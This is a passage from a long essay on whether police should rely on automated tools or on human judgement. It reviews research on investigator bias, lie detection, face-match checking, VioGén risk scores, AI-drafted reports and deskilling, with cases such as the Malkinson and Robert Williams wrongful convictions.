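Supporters of automation can object that a person with real authority to overrule a good machine will sometimes do harm. Suppose that software judges whether each of 1,000 pairs of burglaries had the same offender, and gets 900 right. An analyst then reverses 100 of its answers, 30 of them wrong and 70 right, which leaves only 860 right. The analyst was three times as good as chance at finding the software's mistakes but still made the result worse. On a yes-or-no question, reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake, which becomes harder as the machine improves.

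The arithmetic is sound, and for some tasks it should be decisive. If software matches photographs of stolen bicycles to adverts better on its own than when an officer adjusts its answers, the officer should leave its matches unchanged and check the bicycle's frame number before accusing the seller.

But it treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that the machine proposes arrests and an officer blocks 100 of them, including 30 of innocent people. If a wrongful arrest does five times as much harm as a delayed one, the officer has prevented 150 units of harm and caused 70. A force could therefore let officers freely reject the machine's suspects but require independent evidence before they add a suspect of their own. It would take experiments on human checking to find out how often officers would block the wrongful arrests. Accountability is also still a reason to involve people,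 since even a more accurate system needs someone who can explain an arrest and put it right.

### Refusing to build the robots

For people who distrust the police, an officer in charge of the machine is no comfort. Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots*, argue that roboticists should refuse to work with American police at all. This goes further than Asaro's call to stop designing robots that use force, and echoes #NoJusticeNoRobots, an open letter and petition campaign of 2020. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

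1. Researchers should collaborate only with people they have good reason to trust.
2. Working with a police officer also requires trust in the officer's department and in policing as an institution.
3. The history and conduct of American policing give no good reason for that trust.
4. Researchers should therefore refuse, however harmless the project or decent the officer.

Williams and Haring compare two projects by an imaginary roboticist, Rita. Her hospital delivery robot could in theory push patients down the stairs, but she has no reason to think that anyone at the hospital wants to do that. Her police bomb-disposal robot also has a good purpose, but they cite a 2018 case in Maine in which police strapped explosives to a robot and bombed the home of a mentally ill resident. Williams and Haring also describe risks that would remain even if the robot were never used. A university that works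 with the police lends them its reputation, and may put off students from communities that the police have mistreated.

Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, gives a less sweeping answer in the lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025). He shares the fear of a "robotic police state" but supports robots in situations that police have specified in writing beforehand, since nobody wants officers to risk their lives unnecessarily. About 60 American departments already use Spot, a robot the size of a German Shepherd. With written limits, Rita has to trust the police less, because she and the public can see when a department breaks them. Williams and Haring could reply that seeing a breach does not stop it, and Liberty's complaint about the British covenant shows that written promises can go unfulfilled.

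Refusal also works only if the police cannot easily get the machine elsewhere. Williams and Haring think roboticists can keep robots from the police because robots are specialised and hard to acquire without their help. That is plausible for a new research robot, less plausible for one already on sale, and barely plausible for a language model that a force can buy with its office software. Their argument is also about American police, whereas most British officers do not carry guns.

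I think refusing a police robot is most justified when the department wants one that could carry a weapon and won't accept written limits on its use. Refusal is hardest to defend for bomb disposal, where the alternative may be sending a person in a padded suit.

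## How well human investigators judge evidence and people

Leaving Cole's arrest to a detective protects him only if the detective weighs the evidence well. Accountability and mercy may justify human decisions even when people judge badly, but many defenders of human judgement also believe it is more accurate than a machine's. Psychologists have tested parts of that belief on police officers for more than twenty years. In these tests, officers have done better at interviewing than at judging who is guilty or who is lying.

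### Evidence against a favoured suspect

Tunnel vision means fixing on one suspect or theory and discounting the evidence against it. Psychologists usually study it as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing view.

Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, gave 50 criminal investigators and 68 undergraduates the same facts from a homicide case. Some participants first read that jealousy gave the prime suspect a motive, while others read that somebody else might have committed the crime. The students blamed the prime suspect only if they had read about the jealousy, but the investigators did so whichever version they had read.

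The investigators seem to have expected the person in the file to be guilty. This differs slightly from tunnel vision, because they did not bend the evidence to fit the theory they had just read. The expectation may be reasonable in their work, where many prime suspects are guilty, but it is a bad one for a detective who is supposed to notice innocent explanations, such as that Cole may only have been buying cigarettes.

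In a further experiment, described in Ask's doctoral thesis (2006), forty-nine investigators judged a witness who either supported or contradicted the main theory of a homicide. They thought the statement less reliable when it contradicted the theory, even though the witness had the same background and the same view of events in both versions.

Some of that doubt is sensible. If phone records and fingerprints point to one man, a passer-by who describes another may well be mistaken. But a detective risks counting the theory twice, first by dismissing the witness who saw a blue bicycle on the assumption that Cole did it, and then by becoming surer of Cole's guilt because no reliable witness contradicts the case.

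Witness evidence is particularly easy to reinterpret to fit a theory. Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) found that police recruits would accept an identification made from ten metres if it fitted their theory, reasoning that anyone can see a face at that distance, but would say ten metres was too far if the identification did not fit. The recruits had less room to reinterpret DNA evidence.

Naming a suspect early makes investigators' judgement worse. In *Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) gave students a mock homicide file with ballistics reports, photographs and interviews with 22 witnesses. The early pages point to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him, he has no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as a man who bought cigarettes three blocks away, fifteen minutes before the shooting. Later pages weaken the case against him. The shooting probably happened an hour later than police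 had thought, the victim had cocaine in his bedroom, and a nephew with a gambling problem stood to inherit half the victim's fortune.

O'Brien measured bias by having the students take a 36-question memory test, explain the awkward evidence, and pick the three most promising of 25 possible lines of enquiry, eight of which concerned Briggs. In a companion paper, *Prime Suspect*, she found that students who had to name a suspect partway through the file became more inclined to confirm that person's guilt than students who read on without naming anyone.

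She also found that students showed less bias when they listed reasons why their suspect might be innocent, but not when they only thought of other possible suspects. This casts doubt on guidance that tells detectives to consider several hypotheses, because a detective can write down four explanations in the log and still investigate only one.

Expecting to have to convince somebody has the opposite effect. In one of the *Recipe for Bias* experiments, with 123 students, some expected other people to rate how persuasively they argued their case. Compared with students who had no such task, they read ambiguous evidence as more damaging to Briggs and wanted more enquiries into him. They also changed their general opinions, such as how far to trust an identification, in ways that supported the case against him. O'Brien had prosecutors in mind, but a detective who must persuade a prosecutor to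 accept a case is in much the same position.

### Testing the remedy on police officers

O'Brien's participants were students, and her remedy has done less well with police. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong*, tested a version of it on 293 current and future German officers, using a real wrongful conviction from the Netherlands. In June 2000 a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam and killed one of them. Police fixed on Kees B, who had earlier propositioned a boy in the same park. He confessed, and a court convicted him, although he did not match the surviving child's description and his work records showed he could not have arrived in time. Years later another man confessed, and DNA confirmed his guilt.

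The officers read a version of the case that first made Kees B look guilty. Half then named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against that person, while the other half described two ways the crime might have happened. Next, all the officers received the work records, which in this version left Kees B at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and escape. Some officers had to list how this evidence supported their first answer, and others had to list how it contradicted that answer.

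Neither instruction made the officers more accurate. The four groups gave Kees B average guilt ratings between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. The officers who had looked for contradictions were no more willing to clear him than those who had looked for support.

The instructions did affect what the officers wanted to do next. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more enquiries that could prove a theory wrong, and those who had described what might have happened proposed more enquiries into the evidence and fewer into a particular person. That would help, since a good enquiry can clear a suspect whom the detective still believes guilty. But both effects are less convincing because they weakened when Lenz and colleagues counted only the 237 officers who had followed their instructions properly.

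There may also have been little bias to remove. In a small pilot study, people who read only the opening pages rated Kees B at 51 and an unknown attacker at 41, a gap too small to be reliable. The instructions took minutes, whereas the Dutch police method that Lenz and colleagues modelled them on continues throughout an investigation. Since the Schiedam case, Dutch forces have also brought in an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory. This seems to help somewhat if the team's leader is willing to listen.

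It is harder to say how often tunnel vision ruins real cases. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that the criminologists Kim Rossmo and Joycelyn Pollock studied 50 wrongful convictions and other failed investigations and found confirmation bias in 80% of the wrongful convictions. But they chose those cases because the police had failed, so the sample leaves out detectives who fixed early on the right person, and there may be many of them. Hindsight is another problem. Ask found that police trainees thought an identity parade less suggestive once they learned that the witness had not picked the suspect, although the parade was the same. Researchers who already know that a convicted man was innocent may likewise see bias in decisions that looked reasonable at the time.

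### Telling lies from truth

Detectives also claim to read people, and there is much more evidence on this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truth without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

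Suppose a detective with these average abilities interviews 100 witnesses, 20 of whom are lying. The detective will disbelieve about nine of the liars and about 31 of the 80 honest people, so more than three-quarters of those disbelieved will be telling the truth.

Professional experience made little difference to accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and other people judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. The experts included judges, psychiatrists and auditors as well as police. Across the wider set of studies, experts were somewhat more suspicious, but they were no more accurate once the researchers had allowed for differences between the studies.

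People with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. This finding is worrying for innocent suspects. Cole has such a reason, so he may look shifty to the detective even while telling the truth about the cigarettes.

People who read only a transcript separated lies from truth about as well as people who watched and heard the speaker, while people who watched silent video did little better than chance. Software that reads a transcript without seeing Cole's face therefore misses very little that would help a person catch him lying, though it may miss a hesitation that would have prompted a good follow-up question.

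Most of these studies used students telling strangers lies of little consequence, so detectives can fairly object that real interviews are different. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) tested that objection by showing 99 British police officers clips of real suspects whose statements the researchers could check against other evidence. The officers were right about 65% of the time. This is clearly better than 54%, but no members of the public judged the same clips, so the suspects may have been easier to read. An officer who is wrong about one statement in three should not rely on such an impression to arrest anyone. Officers who looked for the signs people commonly associate with lying, such as averted eyes and fidgeting, did worse than the others.

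Detectives do much better when they can compare what someone says with what they already know. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview a person who had or had not stolen a wallet in a staged theft. Half had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, and they judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. In Cole's case, the detective would ask where he went that evening before mentioning the shop's footage. A guilty man who did not know about the camera might deny having been near the shop, but Cole volunteered that he had bought cigarettes there.

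The method works because the suspect does not know what the detective knows. It takes planning and self-control, but no special skill at reading faces. Software could help by listing the points where a suspect's account should match the evidence.

### Getting people to talk

The evidence of human skill is stronger for persuading a suspect to talk. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison and colleagues (2013) studied 288 hours of recordings of 58 British police interviewers questioning terrorism suspects. They scored how well the interviewers showed empathy, adapted to the suspect and respected the suspect's right to decide whether to talk. They also scored how much useful information the interviews produced, such as names, places, times and motives.

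Suspects engaged more with interviewers who scored well on rapport, and gave more information as a result. Even a little sarcasm or hostility from the interviewer made suspects cooperate less and reveal less. Interviewers could maintain rapport while being firm about the evidence, provided that they did not bully or humiliate the suspect.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from real interviews in very serious cases. But nobody assigned interviewers to suspects at random, and it is easier to be patient with a suspect who is already talking. Courts later convicted every suspect in the study, so the study cannot show how the same methods work on innocent people.

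International experts drew up the *Méndez Principles* (2021) and named them after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations torture investigator. The principles recommend that police, whomever they are questioning, build rapport, presume innocence and look for accurate information instead of a confession. The presumption of innocence is hard to keep up after an arrest. In experiments, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018) found that suspects faced more questions that assumed their guilt if police had apprehended them.

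Rapport is therefore a good reason for people to conduct interviews, but it does not follow that they should make the final judgement about what an interview proves. An officer who has spent six hours winning a suspect's trust may be badly placed to judge whether the suspect's story is true. A colleague who has only read the transcript can spot lies almost as well and has no relationship with the suspect to protect.

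### Whether experience helps

If detectives learn judgement on the job, experienced ones should make better decisions than new ones. Dando and Ormerod (2017), in *Analysing investigative decision logs*, looked for signs of this in logs that British detectives kept during investigations of serious crime. Senior officers recorded more hypotheses early on than inexperienced ones, and they moved between different hypotheses both early and late in the case. On paper, this is the opposite of tunnel vision, but senior officers may also have learned that reviewers look for alternatives in the log, and a reader cannot tell from the log whether its author took them seriously.

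*The Making of an Expert Detective*, a thesis by Fahsing (2016), describes an experiment with experienced homicide detectives and new officers from England and Norway. They read about two missing people and wrote down possible explanations and what they would do next. The researchers compared their answers with a list that senior homicide experts had agreed on. In England the experienced detectives did far better than the new officers, but in Norway they did no better.

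The most likely reason is training, since English detectives had to go through a national programme before they could lead a major investigation, and Norway had no programme as structured. The comparison cannot prove this because the two groups also differed in other ways, such as how many murders they had dealt with. The experts' list also measures how closely detectives think like experts, which usually helps an investigation but does not show whether they would find the missing person.

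The German experiment found even less evidence that experience improves judgement. Years of police work made no measurable difference to how guilty officers rated Kees B, who was innocent, and those who had worked in criminal investigation offices rated him about nine points guiltier than the others did. Experience probably improves judgement where a force teaches detectives to look for alternative explanations and tells them when they were wrong. Such feedback is hard to provide, because a detective who helps to convict an innocent man may not hear about the mistake for twenty years.

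### How police convicted Andrew Malkinson

In the early hours of 19 July 2003, a man attacked a 33-year-old woman as she walked home beside a motorway embankment in Little Hulton, Salford. He strangled her until she lost consciousness and raped her. At an identity parade, she later picked out Andrew Malkinson, a security guard at a local shopping centre. In 2004 a jury convicted him, and he received a life sentence with a minimum term of seven years. He was innocent, and he served 17 years because he would not admit to the crime.

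No forensic evidence ever linked Andrew Malkinson to the attack, according to LBC's *'Two decades of vilification'*. Some evidence at the time pointed away from him: the victim remembered scratching her attacker's face deeply, but people who saw Malkinson at work the next day saw no scratch. When she saw him in court, she told a senior officer that she was no longer sure. The officer put this down to "trial nerves", according to her later evidence, reported in The Justice Gap's *Andrew Malkinson calls for those responsible for his wrongful conviction to be 'held to account'*.

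When the Court of Appeal quashed Malkinson's conviction in 2023, it found that police had also failed to disclose evidence to the defence. This included photographs of the victim's hand, which supported her account of the scratch, and the criminal records of two other witnesses who had identified him.

Meanwhile, police did not investigate Paul Quinn, a known sex offender who was living nearby. His DNA was added to the national database in 2012. James Burley, who investigated the case for the charity Appeal, says that by then the authorities had for some years held a DNA profile from the victim's clothing that did not match Malkinson. Nobody ran that profile against the database again until 2022, when it matched Quinn. A search in 2012 could have found the man responsible eight years before Malkinson left prison in 2020.

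A jury convicted Quinn in April 2026. Pylas (2026) reports in *Father of 6 imprisoned for rape following one of UK's worst miscarriages of justice* that a judge sentenced him in June to 21 years in custody and three more on licence. The failures went beyond the original detectives. A 2024 review by the barrister Chris Henley found that several failings had deprived Malkinson of a chance to clear his name a decade before his release, according to Salford Now's *How innocent man was jailed and the real perpetrator of a rape* (2026). Two heads of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the body that examines possible miscarriages of justice, have resigned.

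Simple software could have found the missed DNA match. Each night, a computer can compare every unmatched profile from a serious crime with every new entry in the database, without any judgement. Appeal now wants a rule requiring regular searches. Software could also have checked each prosecution witness against police records and reported any convictions to the prosecutor.

The scratch is a harder case. A language model that read the victim's statement alongside those of Malkinson's colleagues would very probably flag the contradiction, but the police and the jury already knew about it. Their mistake was to give it too little weight next to a confident identification. A machine that gave it more weight could have helped Malkinson only if someone had taken its answer seriously.

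A program that listed known sex offenders living near Little Hulton might well have named Quinn. But the same kind of list would have led the Dutch police to Kees B, the wrong man, whom they fixed on because of his history. In Salford, the list would have been useful if detectives had tried to rule out each person on it, by DNA or an alibi, and harmful if they had assumed the first person listed was the culprit.

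A machine could have caught the "trial nerves" remark only if somebody had recorded it. A duty to record a witness's doubts and pass them to the defence would help more there than any software, though an officer can break that duty too. Five former officers and one serving officer are under investigation over the case, one of them for possible crimes. If investigators find that officers deliberately hid or destroyed evidence, then part of the problem was dishonesty, which better judgement would not fix.

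### Investigators and language models on the same file

These human failures do not show that a machine would do better. None of the experiments on tunnel vision described above gave the same file to both investigators and a language model.

In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), language models judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one set of results, the models recognised about 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the true statements. With equal numbers of each, that is 53% accuracy overall, almost the same as the human average. But while people tend to err by believing liars, these models mostly erred by judging honest people to be lying, which could do serious harm in police work. In another setting, where people talked about their friends, the models were instead biased towards judging statements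 true. Newer models may do better.

A model may have an advantage over a detective with tunnel vision because it can reread the file without remembering its first theory. Even people from outside the team find it difficult to set aside a theory they know about. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked independent crime analysts to assess a realistic investigation, and those who knew what the detectives believed were influenced by it. A force could remove the detectives' opinions from the evidence on Cole and give it to a model several times, with the documents in a different order each time. It would be a warning sign if the most likely suspect changed with the order.

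Removing the opinions from a case file would not undo their effect on which evidence police collected. Once police had settled on Malkinson, they collected statements about him. The file had nothing comparable on Quinn, so a new reader, human or machine, would have found only one suspect in it. A model's answer also depends on its instructions. If a detective asks it to set out the case against Cole, it will produce one, much as O'Brien's students built a case against Briggs when they expected to have to argue it.

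Researchers could run the missing comparison between language models and people fairly cheaply, using the case files that O'Brien and Lenz and colleagues have already given to people. The Schiedam case would need more disguise than in the German experiment, where a new name for Kees B was enough to keep officers from recognising him, because a language model has probably read about the case and might know the answer. The comparison would also need to record what evidence each investigator asks for, as well as guilt ratings. A model that rated Kees B at 45 but asked for his work records on the first day would have helped him more than an officer who rated him at 30 and asked for nothing.

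## Whether people who check a machine's output catch its errors

Until researchers run that comparison, a cautious police force will probably let software propose an answer and have a detective check it. This protects Cole only if the detective notices when the software is wrong. Critics mostly fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have documented this bias in aviation and health care. An experiment with Dutch police officers suggests a different problem, that officers trust a machine more when it agrees with them.

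### Advice that fits what the officer already thinks

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch street-level officers up to three short cases: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose which of two locations to go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

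The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which place most would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to leave by the motorway in a fast car. The system randomly recommended either the place near the motorway or the other one, and sometimes added a one-sentence reason.

Officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched their professional judgement, and about 4.9 when it did not. The more they trusted the advice, the more likely they were to follow it. The reasons made no significant difference.

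Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted AI advice more when it confirmed what they already thought. They conclude that officers trust it only then, which is too strong, since even advice that contradicted the officers scored above the middle of the scale. The experiment doesn't show how often officers catch errors, because neither place was the right answer, but it does suggest that they are most likely to miss errors that fit what they already believe. A detective who already suspects Cole will probably question a face search that points to someone else and accept one that points to Cole, whichever is correct. Officers are therefore a poor safeguard against a machine whose output reflects their own prejudices, and they may be reluctant to accept output that doesn't.

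Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, also looked for automation bias and did not find it, even in an experiment with 1,345 civil servants. In their earlier experiments, members of the public were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a scandal over childcare benefits, which had just exposed the harm done by an algorithm Dutch authorities relied on, had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert over time.

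### Checking a face match

Face matching is a more direct measure of checking than trust, because the researchers know who is in each photograph and can count the mistakes.

Passport officers are not very good at comparing faces, even though it is part of their job. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a photo-matching test.

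The results of a police face search are harder to check, because everyone on the list resembles the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists, using real passport photographs, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each passport applicant, commercial software searched more than a million images and picked out the most similar faces. Participants saw eight faces and had 18 seconds to choose the applicant or say the applicant was not there. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

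| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers scored, but would have caught no frauds. The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and length of service made no difference to their scores. White and colleagues think the software makes the job harder, because a search of a million faces finds better lookalikes than any person could. Officers may do even worse in real conditions, because fraudulent applications are rare and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

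None of these participants knew which face the software had selected. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of telling people the software's answer. They showed 376 volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw the pairs without a label. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the label came from either a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for some volunteers and "different" for others, so the labels did not reliably indicate the correct answer.

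| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. Labels from a person had as much influence as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. A sergeant asked to check a computer's match is therefore in much the same position as one asked to check a colleague's.

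The effect was modest, and volunteers rejected three-quarters of the pairs that were wrongly labelled "same person". But they were under no time pressure and had no reason to expect the labels to be right. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), the labels were right three times as often as they were wrong, and participants followed them even when told to ignore them. Participants found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge a pair correctly with no label. Haste adds to the problem, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

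Advice from a real face-recognition system can still make people more accurate than they are alone, as it did in an earlier experiment described in the same 2025 study. But *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) notes that modern systems are often much better than the average person, and that people working with them fall far short of the ideal, in which the person and the system would correct each other's mistakes.

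### The scores that Spanish police left alone

Since 2007, Spain has relied on police officers to check a machine's output in cases where a mistake can be fatal. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén. A formula weighs the answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels officers occasionally check on her discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

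Officers can raise the risk level VioGén assigns to a woman if they think she is in more danger than the formula suggests. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, takes this as evidence that officers have handed their judgement over to the system.

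That may be true, but the percentage cannot prove it. If the formula were right in 95% of cases and officers corrected the other 5%, the figure would be the same even though officers had caught every error. A researcher would need to know what happened to the women whose scores the officers left alone. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) still uses the figure to describe how officers behave, twelve years after the study and a year after a major reform of the system.

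Sanz Gallardo cites a New York Times analysis of 247 women who were killed after the police had assessed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk, including Lobna Hemid, who was killed in 2022 after a low rating. An officer could have raised the level in each of these cases, but either did not or did not raise it enough. VioGén has produced nearly three million assessments, and the analysis left out women who received a low rating and came to no harm, so it does not give the system's error rate.

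Some of these errors would be hard for any officer to catch. Women often hold back information because they are afraid, depend on the man for money or worry about their immigration status. The officer then has the same incomplete answers as the formula. The officer's one advantage is having seen the woman in person, since her manner may contradict what she says, but a busy officer may not act on that impression. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload grows.

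The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. The 2025 reform abolished the "no risk" category and requires officers to record more about each woman's circumstances. This gives anyone checking a score more information to judge it by, but there are no published figures on whether officers now change more of the scores.

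### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. Several people who handled the case could have prevented the arrest that followed, which Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2020.

The first was an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, who ran a still from the shop's camera through a face search in March 2019. The picture was poor and the thief wore a cap, so the examiner could have declined to run the search. It returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, and the examiner sent his name to the Detroit police.

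The detective had the examiner's report, which stated that the match was only a lead, not a positive identification, and was not probable cause for an arrest. The detective could have tried to find out where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams later found that he had posted a video from his car at about that time, on his way home from work.

Police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked him out, but she had seen the thief only in the same footage. The line-up was therefore a second comparison between the same bad picture and the same man, although it looked like independent evidence. The officials who approved the arrest warrant could have asked what the witness had seen, or what else connected Williams with the shop.

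Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day detectives showed him the still, and he held it beside his face. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong. The police still held him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest. Detroit later settled his lawsuit and restricted arrests based on face searches.

Everyone who checked the match before the arrest seems to have done so by comparing faces, the method that White and colleagues found unreliable. Nobody looked for evidence that could have shown the software was wrong, such as a phone record or an alibi.

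A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face search, and found that officers had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. More cases have emerged since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 after a face search and a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

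These counts are minimums, because defendants may never learn that police identified them through a face search. They also cannot show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, since nobody knows how many searches American police make. They are better evidence of how checks fail. In New York, for example, an officer could have raised a serious doubt by measuring the suspect's height.

### Reports that officers sign but do not write

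An officer who checks a machine-drafted report has an advantage over one who checks a facial recognition match, because the officer checking the report was usually present at the events it describes. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report. The officer corrects the draft and signs it.

The main selling point of AI help with police reports is speed. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of this claim with 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, the trial found no significant difference in how long reports took with and without AI help. An analysis of about 6,000 reports over a year gave the same result.

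The trial measured time but not accuracy, so its result has two possible explanations. Officers may have used the time they saved on writing to check the drafts carefully, which would benefit anyone named in a report. Or correcting a draft may take as long as writing one. Either way, a department that bought the program to save time will be tempted to rush the checking.

Police in Heber City, Utah, learned early that reports drafted by software need checking. In a case reported in early 2026, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had treated the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, as part of the incident.

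Plausible errors are more dangerous than the one in that report, which nobody would sign by accident. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have attributed a death threat to the suspect. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. Calder and colleagues describe how an error of this kind could affect an English case. If a model added something to a witness statement, it could make a weak case look stronger and lead the prosecutor to charge someone who should have gone free.

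An officer's memory is also a less reliable check than it seems. The officer may read the draft before trying to recall the incident, and misleading summaries can create false memories, as the experiment with the news article showed. A supervisor who reads the report later has no memory of the incident to compare it with.

Suppose a force produces 1,000 drafts a month and 5% of them contain a serious error. At first the reviewers are careful and catch 60% of the errors. After a year of mostly good drafts, they skim and catch 30%.

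| Situation | Drafts with errors | Errors caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A year later, same software | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| A year later, if the software had improved and reviewers had stayed careful | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The number of bad reports that reach the prosecutor rises from 20 to 35 a month, although the software has not changed. The chief constable may not notice, because the force can count only corrections, which have fallen from 30 a month to 15. Corrections would also have fallen to 15 if the supplier had halved the error rate and the reviewers had stayed as careful as before, but then only 10 bad reports a month would reach the prosecutor. The force cannot tell from its own records which of these has happened.

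Better software does not remove the problem. If the supplier halves the error rate but reviewers catch only 30% of errors, 17 or 18 will remain, nearly as many as in the first month. Reviewers may even become less careful because they will see fewer mistakes.

Comparing each draft with the signed report would at least show what officers corrected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft and that an Axon manager had described this as a way to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Some American states have since passed laws on keeping drafts.

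### Whether checkers keep their skills

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors because they no longer do the work themselves. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) describes "deskilling", in which machines take over so much of a job that workers lose their skills and fail to learn new ones. Joh gives the example of a metalworker who switches from filing parts by hand to operating a machine that files them, and gradually loses the technical knowledge of the trade. Joh expects something similar in policing as software takes over report writing, surveillance and, above all, the recognition of suspicious behaviour.

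Joh is mainly concerned with the legal consequences. American courts defer to police officers because they assume that training and experience let officers see what others miss. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court thought it would have been poor police work for an officer with 30 years' experience to ignore what he had seen. Joh argues that courts will have to reconsider that deference if software has been forming the suspicions. Joh also doubts that a person overseeing a complex machine can take in everything it detects, react as fast as it does or even recognise an error. Together these points suggest that supervision could weaken over time, because each new group of checkers would have done less of the work they are checking.

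This was a prediction, and evidence from policing is still lacking, but there is some from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but it suggests that experienced people can lose a skill within months.

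Deskilling matters only where officers have a skill to lose. Officers who label almost every block in New York a high-crime area, or who match faces no better than students, have little skill to lose at those tasks. But they could lose skill at interviewing and at asking what else could explain a piece of evidence. A detective who has never built a case without software may not know how to look for the phone record that would clear Cole. The proposal by Ogbonna and colleagues that officers should sometimes work without language models makes most sense for skills like these.

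### What improves checking

Choosing the right people helps. Individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20% to 85%, and the specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better than their colleagues. But there were only seven specialists, and the researchers could not tell whether they did better because of natural ability, better feedback or more practice discussing difficult cases. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by how well they do the task in tests rather than by how long they have done it. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) tried this with students and found that selecting those with high screening scores raised accuracy by only about 7%, less than combining the separate answers of several people did.

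Howard and colleagues' finding about labels is why the officer's answer needs to be separate from the software's. A force could have an officer compare the faces and write down a conclusion before learning which one the software ranked first. Howard and colleagues describe a version for forensic work, in which an examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's result and a third person combines the two. This takes longer. It is practical for a robbery investigation but too slow for an officer watching live alerts at a railway station.

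Explanations have helped less than their supporters hoped. The Dutch officers did not trust advice more when it came with a reason, and Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. The reasons in the Dutch experiment were only a sentence long and gave officers nothing to verify. Links to the source records, as in the missing-persons tool, are more promising because officers can use them to check the output.

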